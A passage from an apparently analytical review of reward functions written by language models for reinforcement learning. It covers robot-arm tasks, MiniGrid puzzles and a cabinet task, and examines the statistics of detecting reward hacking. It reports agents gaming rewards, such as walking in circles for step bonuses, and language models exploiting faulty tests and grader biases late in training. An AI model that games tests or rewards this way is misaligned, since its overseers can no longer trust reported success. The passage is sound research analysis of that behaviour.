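Each vᵢ is a quantity such as the size of the action, the jerk or the speed of the object. It adds no penalty below its threshold τᵢ, and above that the penalty grows with the square of the excess. The number λ sets the overall weight. For the two adjustable penalties, the table gives the settings that Yuan and Huang chose as the best compromise, β = 0.01 and λ = 1.

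| Task | Safeguard | Success | Reward–success correlation | Oversized actions | Jerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding | Ensemble | 52% | 0.79 | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| Sliding | Reference policy | 58% | 0.87 | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| Sliding | Physics penalties | 62% | 0.82 | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Pick-and-place | Ensemble | 4% | 0.97 | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Pick-and-place | Reference policy | 93% | 0.72 | 23.3% | 57.5% |
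| Pick-and-place | Physics penalties | 3% | 0.99 | 59.2% | 0.1% |

On the sliding task, all three made movement smoother than the refined reward alone did, but lowered the success rate by 2 to 12 points. On pick-and-place, the agent almost never succeeded with two of them.

Yuan and Huang attribute the ensemble's collapse to a reward too conservative or too sparse to learn from. The two one-shot formulas above show how taking the minimum can produce such a reward. Their minimum is always the sliding formula, because −d − 0.01‖a‖ is never higher than −d and always lower than 1. The success bonus therefore disappears. It would remain only if every reward in the ensemble had one. The minimum also selects whichever function gives the lowest numbers, even if that function is no stricter than the others. And since the lowest function can change from step to step, an agent's total can be lower than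 it would be under any one of the three.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a chosen correlation with the proxy under a reference policy. They avoid the problem of scale by giving all these functions the same average and spread. They then train the agent to do as well as possible under whichever single function in the set gives it the lowest return. In five environments, their agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with an earlier kind of reference-policy penalty. The researchers did not test rewards written by a language model.

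The ensemble's result on sliding raises doubt about how much refinement itself helped. Yuan and Huang describe the ensemble's three rewards as independent, which suggests that GPT-4o wrote them without feedback from training. If so, three first attempts, crudely combined, reached 52%, most of the way from the one-shot reward's 14% to the refined reward's 64%. The original one-shot reward may just have been worse than usual by chance, and the comparison didn't give both methods the same number of tries.

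The reference-policy penalty produced the highest success rate in the study, 93%, but the arm moved more roughly, with larger and faster corrections near the block in the videos. Yuan and Huang think a weak penalty for departing from the reference policy made training easier. With β = 0.1, success fell to 17% on pick-and-place and 6% on sliding, and with β = 1 it fell to 4% and 0%. A strong penalty should produce an agent much like the reference, so either the reference policy was poor or the large penalty disrupted training. Neither possibility explains why a weak penalty helped so much, and with a single run, the improvement may well be luck.

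The report omits the reference policy's own performance. An agent trained only on the sparse reward is the obvious baseline, because Andrychowicz and colleagues had solved all three of their tasks almost perfectly with sparse rewards and hindsight replay (they counted a puck within 20 cm of its target as a success). The report also doesn't test a reward written by a person. Without these comparisons, the results don't show that either generated reward was worth using on these tasks.

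The physics penalties worked well on sliding at λ = 1, where success stayed at 62% and oversized actions fell to about a quarter of their earlier rate. At λ = 10, the agent never succeeded. On pick-and-place, even λ = 0.1 cut success to 27%. Yuan and Huang attribute this to the penalties discouraging the abrupt corrections needed to grip and lift a block.

That doesn't explain why the pick-and-place agent with physics penalties made oversized actions 59.2% of the time, more than any other agent in the table, even though its reward penalized them. It made almost no jerks, so it was probably repeating the same large command. It hardly ever moved the block to the target, so it may have been gaming the penalties, or its policy may have got stuck early in training. Yuan and Huang describe the agent's movements as visibly smooth and don't discuss the 59.2% rate.

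### What the correlation can and cannot detect

The two collapsed agents have correlations of 0.97 and 0.99, among the highest in the study. With 100 test episodes, 3% success means three successes, so the 0.99 reflects little more than three episodes earning far more reward than the other 97. Yuan and Huang recognise part of the problem, noting that a reward can rank rare successes above failures and still be useless for learning.

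The measure also depends on the success rate itself. When one of the two variables is only ever 0 or 1, the correlation equals

(M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p)),

where M₁ and M₀ are the average rewards of successful and failed episodes, s is the standard deviation of reward over all episodes, and p is the share of successes. Suppose successful episodes earn 30 on average with a standard deviation of 9, because some finish sooner than others, and failed episodes earn −10 with a standard deviation of 2. If 3% of episodes succeed, the correlation is 0.94. If 93% succeed, it is 0.76, because differences between quick and slow successes now make up about 40% of the variation, up from about 5%. The reward function is the same in both cases.

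The fall to 0.72 at 93% success therefore doesn't show that the reward had become worse, nor does the 0.99 at 3% show that the physics penalties had improved it.

The low correlation for the one-shot sliding reward is more reliable. If the total rewards followed a bell curve, the highest possible correlation with success would be about 0.64 at a 14% success rate and 0.78 at 64%. This higher maximum may explain a small part of the rise after refinement, but the one-shot reward's correlation of 0.28 is far below 0.64, so the reward tracked success poorly in those episodes.

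If an agent games its reward and fails in every test episode, as the boat that circled the lagoon would have, its success never varies, so the correlation with success is undefined. Yuan and Huang's tables give no correlation for the two settings with 0% success.

A high correlation doesn't rule out hacking either. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that agents hacked proxies that were, in most cases, strongly and positively correlated with the true reward. For this reason, Laidlaw and colleagues measure correlation under an ordinary base policy and treat what happens after training as a separate question.

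The agreement score from the Lunar Lander study, which Muslimani and colleagues had introduced a year earlier, avoids some of these problems. The person can rank trajectories that don't come from the agent under test, so the score can compare a one-shot and a refined reward on the same set. In the sliding task, the set could include direct hits, near misses and pucks that the arm never touched. The score would show whether the refined reward agrees better with the person's ranking, though only for behaviours that somebody thought to include.

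Shihab applied automatic detectors for six kinds of reward hacking to 15,247 training episodes. Yuan and Huang cite this work but didn't run such detectors on their own agents. They describe how smoothly the arm moved in the videos, but not where the pucks stopped.

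## Grid-world puzzles: what goes wrong in generated rewards and what repairs it

Yuan and Huang apparently trained a single agent on each reward, so luck could explain many of the differences they reported. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (May 2026, later revised), Wang, Tang and colleagues used ten random seeds for most of their main comparisons and added many control experiments. Refinement sharply raised success on two puzzles with keys and doors, but the controls suggest that much of the gain came from a better prompt and from having several attempts.

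### Keys, doors and trial runs

The puzzles come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square on the other side. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key, unlock a room and pick up the correct object (Farama Foundation, *Key Corridor*). The agent sees a 7-by-7 patch of the grid and chooses among seven actions, such as turning left, moving forward and picking something up.

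The built-in reward is sparse. Farama Foundation's *Door Key* gives it as

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

for reaching the goal, and 0 for failing.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, writes a Python function that adds to this reward. The function can read facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. It can also store information during an episode, so it can give a bonus only once. An agent then trains on the function for a trial run of 500 episodes, using the same learning algorithm as Eureka. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the loop stops. Otherwise Haiku receives its own code, the success rate, the average reward and any automatic warnings, and writes a new version. After at most three rewrites, a fresh agent trains on the last version for 3,000 episodes.

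The main warning, "REWARD HACKING DETECTED", appears when the agent's average reward per episode, including bonuses, is above 0.5 while its success rate is below 20%. If both numbers are below 0.1, Haiku gets a different warning, that its bonuses are too small. A third warning is meant for agents that have stopped improving, but it requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it could never appear after these trial runs.

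The hacking rule compares the generated reward with an independent measure of success, a comparison that Eureka's prompt did not ask GPT-4 to make. The measure is a good one because the designer only wants the agent to reach the green square. The loop has one weakness that Eureka avoids by returning the best-scoring reward from any round. When Haiku uses all three rewrites, the final agent trains on a version that no trial run has tested.

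### An agent that walked in circles

In the paper's clearest case of reward hacking, a generated reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and collected a high reward, but reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

The reward from circling depends on the step limit, which *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives as 640 for this puzzle. That is ten times the square of the grid's width, and the limit of 360 that *StructRL* (2026) gives for the 6×6 version fits the same formula. An agent that moved forward at every step would earn 640 × 0.02 = 12.8, but a circling agent also has to turn, and turns earn nothing. In the tightest circle, around a block of four squares, the agent alternates forward moves and turns, so it earns 6.4.

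An agent that solves the puzzle in 18 steps gets 0.97 from the built-in reward and at most 0.36 for its steps, for a total of at most 1.33. Even an agent that moves in the tightest circle earns almost five times as much. An agent would earn the most by circling for as long as it could and entering the goal at the last moment, for an extra 0.1.

These totals slightly overstate the incentive to circle, because the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99. With that discount, a reward of 0.02 at every step forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, and 0.02 at every other step is worth about 1. An agent next to the goal would get about 0.99 for stepping onto it. The tightest circle is therefore worth about the same as finishing, and any wider circle is worth more because it has fewer turns.

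The hacking rule would flag this agent, but it would also flag one that had learned nothing, so the agent's circling is better evidence of hacking than the rule's warning. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions moves forward about 91 times in 640 steps and earns 1.8, well above the threshold of 0.5.

### Why a safe bonus pays nothing for a loop

Such loops are an old problem in reward shaping. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal but rode in a loop instead, collecting the same shaping reward again and again. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses that lack the safe form described earlier, called potential-based shaping.

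If Φ(s) is the score, or potential, of state s, the bonus for moving from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ is

Fₜ = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ).

Over T steps, with later bonuses discounted as usual, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)].

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, so the sum collapses like a telescope to

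γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

When γ = 1, this is simply the last potential minus the first. A loop ends where it began, so it earns exactly nothing.

Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and the agent walks in a loop through four squares at distances 3, 2, 3 and 4. Starting from the first, it receives +1 for moving closer, −1 for each of the next two steps away, and +1 for returning to the start. These rewards sum to zero, so the agent gains nothing by completing the loop.

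With a discount below 1, a loop can leave a small gain or loss, but over a long run γᵀΦ(s_T) fades to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states that this shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential at the start. If episodes can end, the potential must be zero at the end for this to hold.

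No potential can produce a flat bonus of 0.02 per forward step. With γ = 1, Φ would have to rise by 0.02 with each step around the circle, yet return to its starting value when the agent completed the loop. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus that isn't potential-based may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment.

### What generated rewards do instead

Language models could write potential-based bonuses, but Haiku usually didn't. It wrote a bonus for each event that seemed important, such as 0.2 for picking up the key, without defining a potential or applying the discount. Some functions also penalized wasting time.

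Wang and colleagues argue that one-time bonuses come close to the safe form. They add a set of markers to the state, one for each milestone, which change from 0 to 1 when the agent reaches it. The potential is then

Φ(s, m) = b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + …,

where mᵢ is the marker for milestone i and bᵢ is its bonus. Picking up the key raises the potential by exactly the key bonus. Since the marker never goes back to 0, dropping the key and picking it up again earns nothing, and no loop pays.

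Strict potential-based shaping would cancel these bonuses when the episode ended, but here an agent that picks up the key, opens the door and then wanders about keeps both. This does little harm in DoorKey, because every successful agent has to collect the same two bonuses and reaching the goal adds to them. The best policy therefore remains much the same. But failed attempts can now receive substantial reward, which is a problem for the hacking rule.

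Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee also assumes the potential stays fixed during training. Rewriting a reward while the same agent keeps learning from it could break that assumption. Wang and colleagues avoid this by training a new agent on each version of the reward.

### Three kinds of faulty reward

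Wang and colleagues sorted 49 generated reward functions by what was wrong with them. The first kind of fault, which they call reward flooding, is when rewards given at every step outweigh the reward for finishing, as with the circling agent. The second, which they call semantic or API misunderstanding, is a mistake about how the environment works. In MiniGrid, for instance, action 0 means "turn left", but a model may mistake it for a direction. The third is a bonus too small to guide the agent.

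Their figures imply 23 cases of flooding and 17 misunderstandings. In one function the bonuses were just too small, and the other eight had mixed faults or no clear fault. A language model also sorted the functions, and 32 of the 34 it placed in the two common categories matched the researchers' labels, which nobody outside the team checked. The model missed eight cases of flooding.

Misunderstandings were more common than flooding in the grid worlds, while flooding dominated in simulated robots. A reward function that confuses turning with walking may only give the agent useless guidance, in which case fixing it would raise the success rate without removing any hack. Flooding is more dangerous, but it is a property of the code, and an agent may solve the puzzle despite it.

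Haiku's work on DoorKey-8×8 with one seed shows a typical repair. The first reward function gave 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. By the calculation above, the holding bonus could be worth about 1 to an agent that held the key forever, roughly as much as reaching the goal. The agent succeeded in 29% of its trial episodes. Haiku then replaced the holding bonus with one for getting further to the right than before, and success rose to 67%. The next version had larger milestone bonuses and more rewards for exploring, and success rose to 78%. For the last version, Haiku removed the exploration rewards, kept one-time bonuses and added a penalty for getting stuck. The final agent succeeded 99% of the time, though it trained six times as long as the agents in the trial runs.

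### Results over ten seeds

Haiku wrote a new reward function for each seed. The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 training episodes. The hand-written rewards come from Wang and colleagues.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
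| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Refinement's gains over one-shot rewards on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor are statistically significant, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. On DoorKey-8×8, the one-shot results had a standard deviation of 47 points, which is possible only if most agents ended up close to 0% or close to 100%. Refinement mainly helped the runs in which the first reward had failed, and it reduced the standard deviation to 3 points.

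On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did best without a generated reward. In LavaGap, the agent must pass through a gap in a strip of lava, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of zero (*Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Neither puzzle has a key or a door to serve as a milestone, and agents often found the goal by themselves, so extra rewards could help less and could still distract them. On both puzzles, refinement recovered part of the performance lost with the one-shot reward. The last two puzzles in the table were too hard for every method.

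Wang and colleagues also trained five agents on each of five DoorKey-8×8 rewards, using the same five seeds for each reward. Differences between the rewards accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (interval 66% to 100%). A failed run on this puzzle therefore usually means a bad reward rather than bad luck in training. For KeyCorridor, the estimate was only 50% (interval 0% to 90%).

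### Feedback, better prompting or more attempts

The refined reward had three advantages over the one-shot reward. The refinement loop used up to 1,500 extra training episodes, its prompts listed common mistakes, and the language model had up to four chances to write a good function. The control experiments separate the effects of these advantages.

Extra training explains none of the refinement loop's gain on DoorKey-8×8, where one-shot rewards reached 57.9% when trained for the same 4,500 episodes as the loop. On KeyCorridor, however, it raised the one-shot result from 31.2% to 54.8%, closing over 40% of the gap to the refined result.

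To test the prompt, Wang and colleagues varied what Haiku received when it rewrote a reward.

| Information for the rewrite | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, with a fixed list of failure types | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, with warnings about the current agent | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Refining the rewards using only numbers helped little. On KeyCorridor, the refined reward did no better than using no generated reward, and worse than the one-shot average. Eureka's earlier ablation without the component report was consistent with this.

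The fixed list accounted for most of the difference on KeyCorridor. It covers three mistakes: giving bonuses at every step, confusing the action numbers, and making bonuses too small. The last item also includes a remedy, which is to track the agent's position and reward progress. The list doesn't depend on how the current agent behaved, so Haiku could have had it before writing its first reward.

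The warnings may have helped, but ten seeds are too few to tell. On DoorKey-8×8, agents scored 10 points higher with the warnings than with the fixed list, but almost all of that difference comes from one seed, whose agent reached 1% with the fixed list and 100% with the warnings. On KeyCorridor the difference is 16 points, with an interval from −14 to 47.

In the repair described above, the trial runs had success rates of 29%, 67% and 78%. The paper's rule for detecting hacking requires a success rate below 20%, and its rule for small bonuses requires one below 10%, so neither warning could have appeared in any round. Haiku removed the bonus for holding the key without being told that hacking had been detected.

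More attempts help too. In another control, Haiku wrote three independent rewards and Wang and colleagues kept the best. This reached about 92% on DoorKey-8×8, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and 24.3% on UnlockPickup. The DoorKey figure is about what chance alone would predict, because if each first attempt works 58% of the time, at least one of three will work 93% of the time. Refinement had the same result on UnlockPickup and higher averages on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, but those differences could be luck.

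Another control worked like a small version of Eureka. Haiku wrote two rewards and improved the better one twice using only the numbers, and the final agent trained on the best of the four. With the same number of model calls and training episodes as the loop with warnings, this control averaged 98.4% against 94.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% against 46.5% on KeyCorridor. Neither difference is statistically clear. Numbers alone had barely helped a loop that kept its last version, but they were enough when the loop could discard its failures. Both loops also had a better prompt than before, which probably helped.

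### The same first reward, with and without refinement

In the strictest test, Wang and colleagues gave the one-shot method a prompt with a full description of the environment, including the meaning of each action, and the advice about common mistakes. For each seed, they trained one agent on the model's first reward and another on the refined version of it. They repeated this with Claude Opus 5, a larger Anthropic model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

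| Model | Task | First reward | Refined reward | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 |

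With the better prompt, Haiku's first attempts scored about 21 points higher on both puzzles than in the main experiment. No function in this test used an invalid action number or an undocumented variable. Good documentation therefore prevented much of the second kind of fault before any agent had trained.

None of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which requires stronger evidence the more comparisons a study makes. However, this is only weak evidence against the repairs. Opus 5 on KeyCorridor improved with four seeds and tied with the other six. The test that Wang and colleagues used ignores ties, and four improvements out of four have a probability of 0.125 under chance. Multiplying by six for the six comparisons gives 0.75, the value in the paper, so even repairing every failed reward could not have produced a significant result.

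The spread of the results suggests that refinement, when it works, repairs failed rewards. For Haiku on DoorKey-8×8, the first rewards had a mean of 79.2% and a standard deviation of 41.8 points, which is what eight near-perfect agents and two complete failures would produce. The refined rewards had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Refinement also seems to have slightly spoiled some rewards that already worked. Better first attempts leave fewer failures to repair, and DeepSeek's first rewards on DoorKey-8×8 left no room for improvement.

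Haiku's refined rewards did much worse on KeyCorridor than in the main experiment, and they also did worse in most of the other repeats.

| KeyCorridor with Haiku and refinement | Seeds | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 10 | 86.7% |
| Baseline for removing single warnings | 3 | 71% |
| Baseline for removing event descriptions | 5 | 55.2% |
| Baseline for changing the hacking rule's reward threshold | Up to 5 | 53.2% |
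| Baseline for changing the hacking rule's success threshold | Up to 5 | 35.4% |
| Comparison with the same first reward and fuller prompt | 10 | 46.5% |

Most of these results are near or below the 54.8% that one-shot rewards reached with longer training. The jump from 31.2% to 86.7% was probably partly due to chance. On DoorKey-8×8, the corresponding repeats were all between 93% and 97%, so that result is much more reliable.

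### When the detector is wrong

The hacking rule can flag an agent that is still making progress. Suppose a reward function gives 0.3 for the key and 0.3 for the door, and after 500 episodes the agent reliably does both but reaches the goal only 10% of the time. Its average reward is about 0.7 and its success rate is below 20%, so Haiku receives a warning about reward hacking. Haiku may then remove the bonuses that were helping the agent learn. Low success is normal at this stage, especially on KeyCorridor, where agents without shaping had a success rate of only 11.7% after 3,000 episodes.

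Wang and colleagues think such false alarms hurt performance. When they removed the hacking detector, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% over three seeds, while success on DoorKey-8×8 rose only from 93% to 95%. They kept the detector because it can catch extreme flooding, but they advise others to switch it off or raise its threshold when an agent is making useful progress.

The KeyCorridor result is weak evidence for this explanation. In the same experiment, removing the warning about agents that had stopped improving lowered success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%. That warning could not have appeared anyway, so the 53-point drop must be due to chance, and a 29-point rise could easily be too.

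Another experiment suggests the opposite. Raising the reward threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 should reduce false alarms, yet success on KeyCorridor fell from 53.2% to 48.2%. Lowering it to 0.3 should cause more false alarms, yet success was 74.0%. With at most five seeds for each setting, these differences are also within the noise. The rule can clearly raise false alarms, but the grid-world experiments don't show how often it did or how the false alarms affected success.

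### Walking robots, where the rule always fires

False alarms are certain on two simulated walking tasks, HalfCheetah, which has two legs, and Hopper, which has one. Both reward forward movement, but neither task defines success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero for every agent. Because average rewards were around 2,000, far above 0.5, Haiku received the hacking warning in every round and kept removing useful parts of its reward functions.

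On HalfCheetah, refined rewards produced an average return of 2,040, compared with 2,190 for one-shot rewards. On Hopper, refined rewards did slightly better, with 525 compared with 485, but agents trained on the simulator's ordinary reward reached 882 when they had as many episodes as the whole refinement loop. Longer training apparently helped more on Hopper than a new reward did.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the hacking rule for these tasks. The new warnings appear if the return falls by more than 10%, or changes by less than 5%, between the first and second halves of a trial run. This ended the false alarms but did not clearly improve the results, which were 2,215 on HalfCheetah and 472 on Hopper. It also left the loop without a test for hacking. If the return comes from the generated reward, an agent that earns more every episode from a trick will trigger neither warning.

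## A simulated cabinet task: when a generated reward can be judged

Wang and colleagues judged each reward after a trial run of 500 episodes. When they extended the trials to 800 episodes, the final success rate on KeyCorridor rose from 40% to 100%, though they used only three seeds. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues published RHyVE, a method they used to find out when during training a comparison between candidate rewards becomes informative. Their main test is the cabinet task from the Eureka benchmark, in which a simulated robot arm has to pull open a drawer.

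### Comparing rewards from the same starting point

Eureka trains a new agent from scratch on every candidate reward. RHyVE instead trains one agent and saves it at several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it makes one copy of the agent per candidate reward. The copies start with the same policy, estimates of future reward and internal state of the learning algorithm. RHyVE then trains each copy briefly on its own reward, for a number of updates L called the fork horizon, and tests all the copies on the same measure of task success.

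Let J(h) be the test score of the copy that trained on reward h from checkpoint t. The local winner is

ĥₜ = argmax J(h),

the reward with the highest score, and its margin is

mₜ = J(ĥₜ) − max J(h) over all h other than ĥₜ.

If three copies score 0.30, 0.22 and 0.05, the first reward wins with a margin of 0.08.

Wu and colleagues repeated each comparison and called a ranking informative if the same reward won at least 75% of the repeats and the lower end of a 95% interval for the margin was above 0.01. The computation required grows with the number of checkpoints, the number of rewards and the fork horizon, so the method suits small sets of candidates.

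Wu and colleagues used three hand-written rewards in their main experiment: a dense one to get the agent started, one that follows the task closely, and an alternative for later in training. They separately tested rewards written by a language model.

### Rankings from a weak agent

The table shows which reward won most often at each checkpoint, how often it won, and whether the ranking was informative. The letters stand for the three rewards, which the published results list only by code.

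| Checkpoint | L = 50 | L = 100 | L = 200 | L = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A, 75% | A, 50% | A, 50% | A, 50% |
| 1,000 | B, 100% | C, 50% | C, 100%, informative | C, 100%, informative |
| 1,500 | B, 75%, informative | B, 100%, informative | C, 50% | C, 100%, informative |
| 2,000 | B, 50% | B, 50% | C, 50% | C, 100% |

At checkpoint 500, no ranking was informative. With the three shorter horizons, the winner led by less than 0.001 on average. Judging by the percentages, each comparison was probably repeated four times. If so, agreement can't fall below 50%, because with only three rewards, at least two of the four repeats must share a winner. If the three rewards were equally good, agreement would still reach 75% or more by chance in a third of such comparisons, so agreement alone is weak evidence.

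Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a weak agent has not yet reached the states that matter for the task. Suppose two reward functions both give points for moving the hand towards the handle, but only one also gives points for pulling the drawer. Until the hand reaches the handle, the two copies receive identical rewards, and any difference between their scores is luck. The test doesn't separate them either, because almost every copy fails it.

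The usefulness of a dense reward can also change as the agent improves. A bonus for keeping the hand near the handle helps when the arm is moving at random. Once the hand is there, the agent can collect the full bonus by staying still, and it may avoid pulling if that risks moving the hand away.

The grid gives more reason to distrust early rankings than to trust later ones. No ranking at checkpoint 2,000 was informative, even though the agent had trained for longer. At checkpoint 1,500, reward B won every trial with a horizon of 100, while reward C won every trial with a horizon of 400, and both rankings counted as informative. Consistent results from short trials can therefore differ from the results of longer ones.

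Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *ORSO* that performance early in training may be misleading. Their method trains a separate agent on each generated reward and shifts training time towards the promising ones as results come in, while still giving some to the others. On a fixed training budget, it found rewards that performed 56% better on average than those from methods like Eureka. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that the best reward always has the highest total performance so far. The changes of winner in the cabinet task suggest that this assumption can fail, although RHyVE's copies, unlike ORSO's agents, start from a shared checkpoint.

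Another way around the problem is to test rewards without relying on the current agent. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) generated rewards for a robot that moves through crowds and first scored them on stored trajectories. It ranked the trajectories by simple rules, with success above progress and progress above collision, then checked how closely each reward's ranking agreed. If the stored set contains successes, this test covers states that an agent early in training would never reach. The surviving rewards went on to short training runs and then to full ones. In the harder of two settings, the resulting robots reached their goal 93.2% of the time, against 86.7% with Eureka. Early tests that take little compute can evidently be part of a good search, but the stored trajectories can't reveal a trick that none of them contains.

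### Peak and final success

Wu and colleagues then compared ways of using the hand-written rewards over a whole training run. The score is based on consecutive successes. The peak is the highest score during training, and the final score is the one at the end. Each row is an average over eight seeds.

| Training on the cabinet task | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Task-faithful reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
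| The same, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Dense reward until round 50, then task-faithful reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward until round 100, then task-faithful reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

With the task-faithful reward alone, agents lost about 90% of their peak score by the end. With the short warm-up, they lost about 58%.

The gain in peak success is uncertain. Four of the eight agents without a warm-up never scored above 0.03, while two scored above 0.6. The warm-up agent had the higher peak for five seeds out of eight, and chance alone would produce an average difference this large about 30% of the time. The second row adds as much training as RHyVE's comparisons use, which closed about 70% of the gap in peak score but did not improve the final score.

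The timing of the switch also mattered, but later switches weren't consistently better or worse. In a further set of runs, also with eight seeds per setting, agents peaked at 0.185 when they switched at round 50, 0.018 at round 500 and 0.419 at round 1,000. The successful switch at round 50 in the earlier runs also came long before checkpoint 1,000, the earliest with an informative ranking. The warm-up result therefore doesn't show that the rankings can identify when to change rewards.

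Agents that trained on the dense reward throughout peaked at 0.013, averaged over five seeds. Wu and colleagues don't report how much of the dense reward these agents collected, so the agents may have hacked it or learned very little.

### Rewards written by a language model

For the cabinet task, a language model wrote 105 reward functions, about 90% of which ran. Wu and colleagues built two families of candidates from rewards like these, one lightly curated and one minimally filtered, and evaluated three rewards from each. They used three seeds to choose a training schedule for each family, then tested that schedule on five other seeds. The table gives peak scores.

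| Candidates | Direct training (8 seeds) | Warm-up until round 50 (8 seeds) | Schedule chosen on held-out seeds (5 seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly curated | 0.145 | 0.207 | 0.298 or 0.125 |
| Minimally filtered | 0.211 | 0.639 | 0.800 |

The last column reports whichever of the two training schedules was chosen for each set of rewards. For the minimally filtered rewards, that was the warm-up, so the rise from 0.639 to 0.800 probably reflects which seeds were in the test. For the lightly curated rewards, it was direct training, and the paper gives two different results for it. The lower one fits the rest of the table better. If direct training averaged 0.145 over eight seeds and 0.298 over five of them, the other three would need a negative average, but a success score can't be negative.

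No schedule was best in every comparison. The warm-up had the higher average over eight seeds for both families, but direct training did better for one of them on the three seeds used for selection. Every schedule reached the maximum score on a task in which a table has to balance a ball, and all of them failed on a task in which the arm has to stack cubes.

Wu and colleagues tried three automatic rules that could switch between the hand-written rewards during training as new comparisons came in. Agents trained under these rules peaked between 0.051 and 0.113, below the 0.215 reached by never switching. Some rules never switched or switched too late, and others followed a reward whose early lead did not last. The comparisons also became less reliable with more candidates. The top-ranked reward was the right one every time with three or five candidates, but only half the time with ten. Eureka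 chooses among up to 16 candidates in each round, though after much longer training runs.

### What a short trial can miss

Wu and colleagues measured success and how well agents retained it, not reward hacking, so what their results imply about hacking is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a weak learner may never find a way to exploit a reward. A reward may therefore pass a trial with a weak agent even though a stronger agent would game it.

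Suppose a reward pays a bonus whenever the drawer moves outwards. An arm that has just learned to tug the handle earns more by opening the drawer further, so its success rises and the reward looks good. A more skilful arm could collect the bonus repeatedly by pushing the drawer back in and pulling it out again. The short trial would not have revealed this, because the first arm couldn't do it.

Other studies have recorded this sequence with rewards that weren't written by language models. Pan and colleagues trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid with a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement. More training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments and found the same rise and fall in 19.3% of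 their experiments.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a language model to write programs and rewarded it for passing a set of tests with known loopholes. The programs' pass rate on complete, correct tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while their pass rate on the faulty tests climbed to 0.86. A trial that ended at step 100 would have missed the decline.

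A low rate of hacking at the start is little reassurance either. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on coding tasks and recorded when hacking first appeared in at least half of a model's attempts. Models that hacked more at the start did not always reach that point sooner. The timing also depended on the order of the tasks, the learning rate and chance. It can also differ between tricks. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models tended to exploit a grader's bias towards a certain tone early in training and its bias towards self-praise later.

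Short or low-compute experiments can still help predict hacking. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model, and it predicted the median onset of hacking in a larger model with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when using five real runs of the larger model. But the simulator learned from recorded training runs, not from the first few steps of the run it was predicting, and it depended on a detector for loopholes the researchers already knew about.

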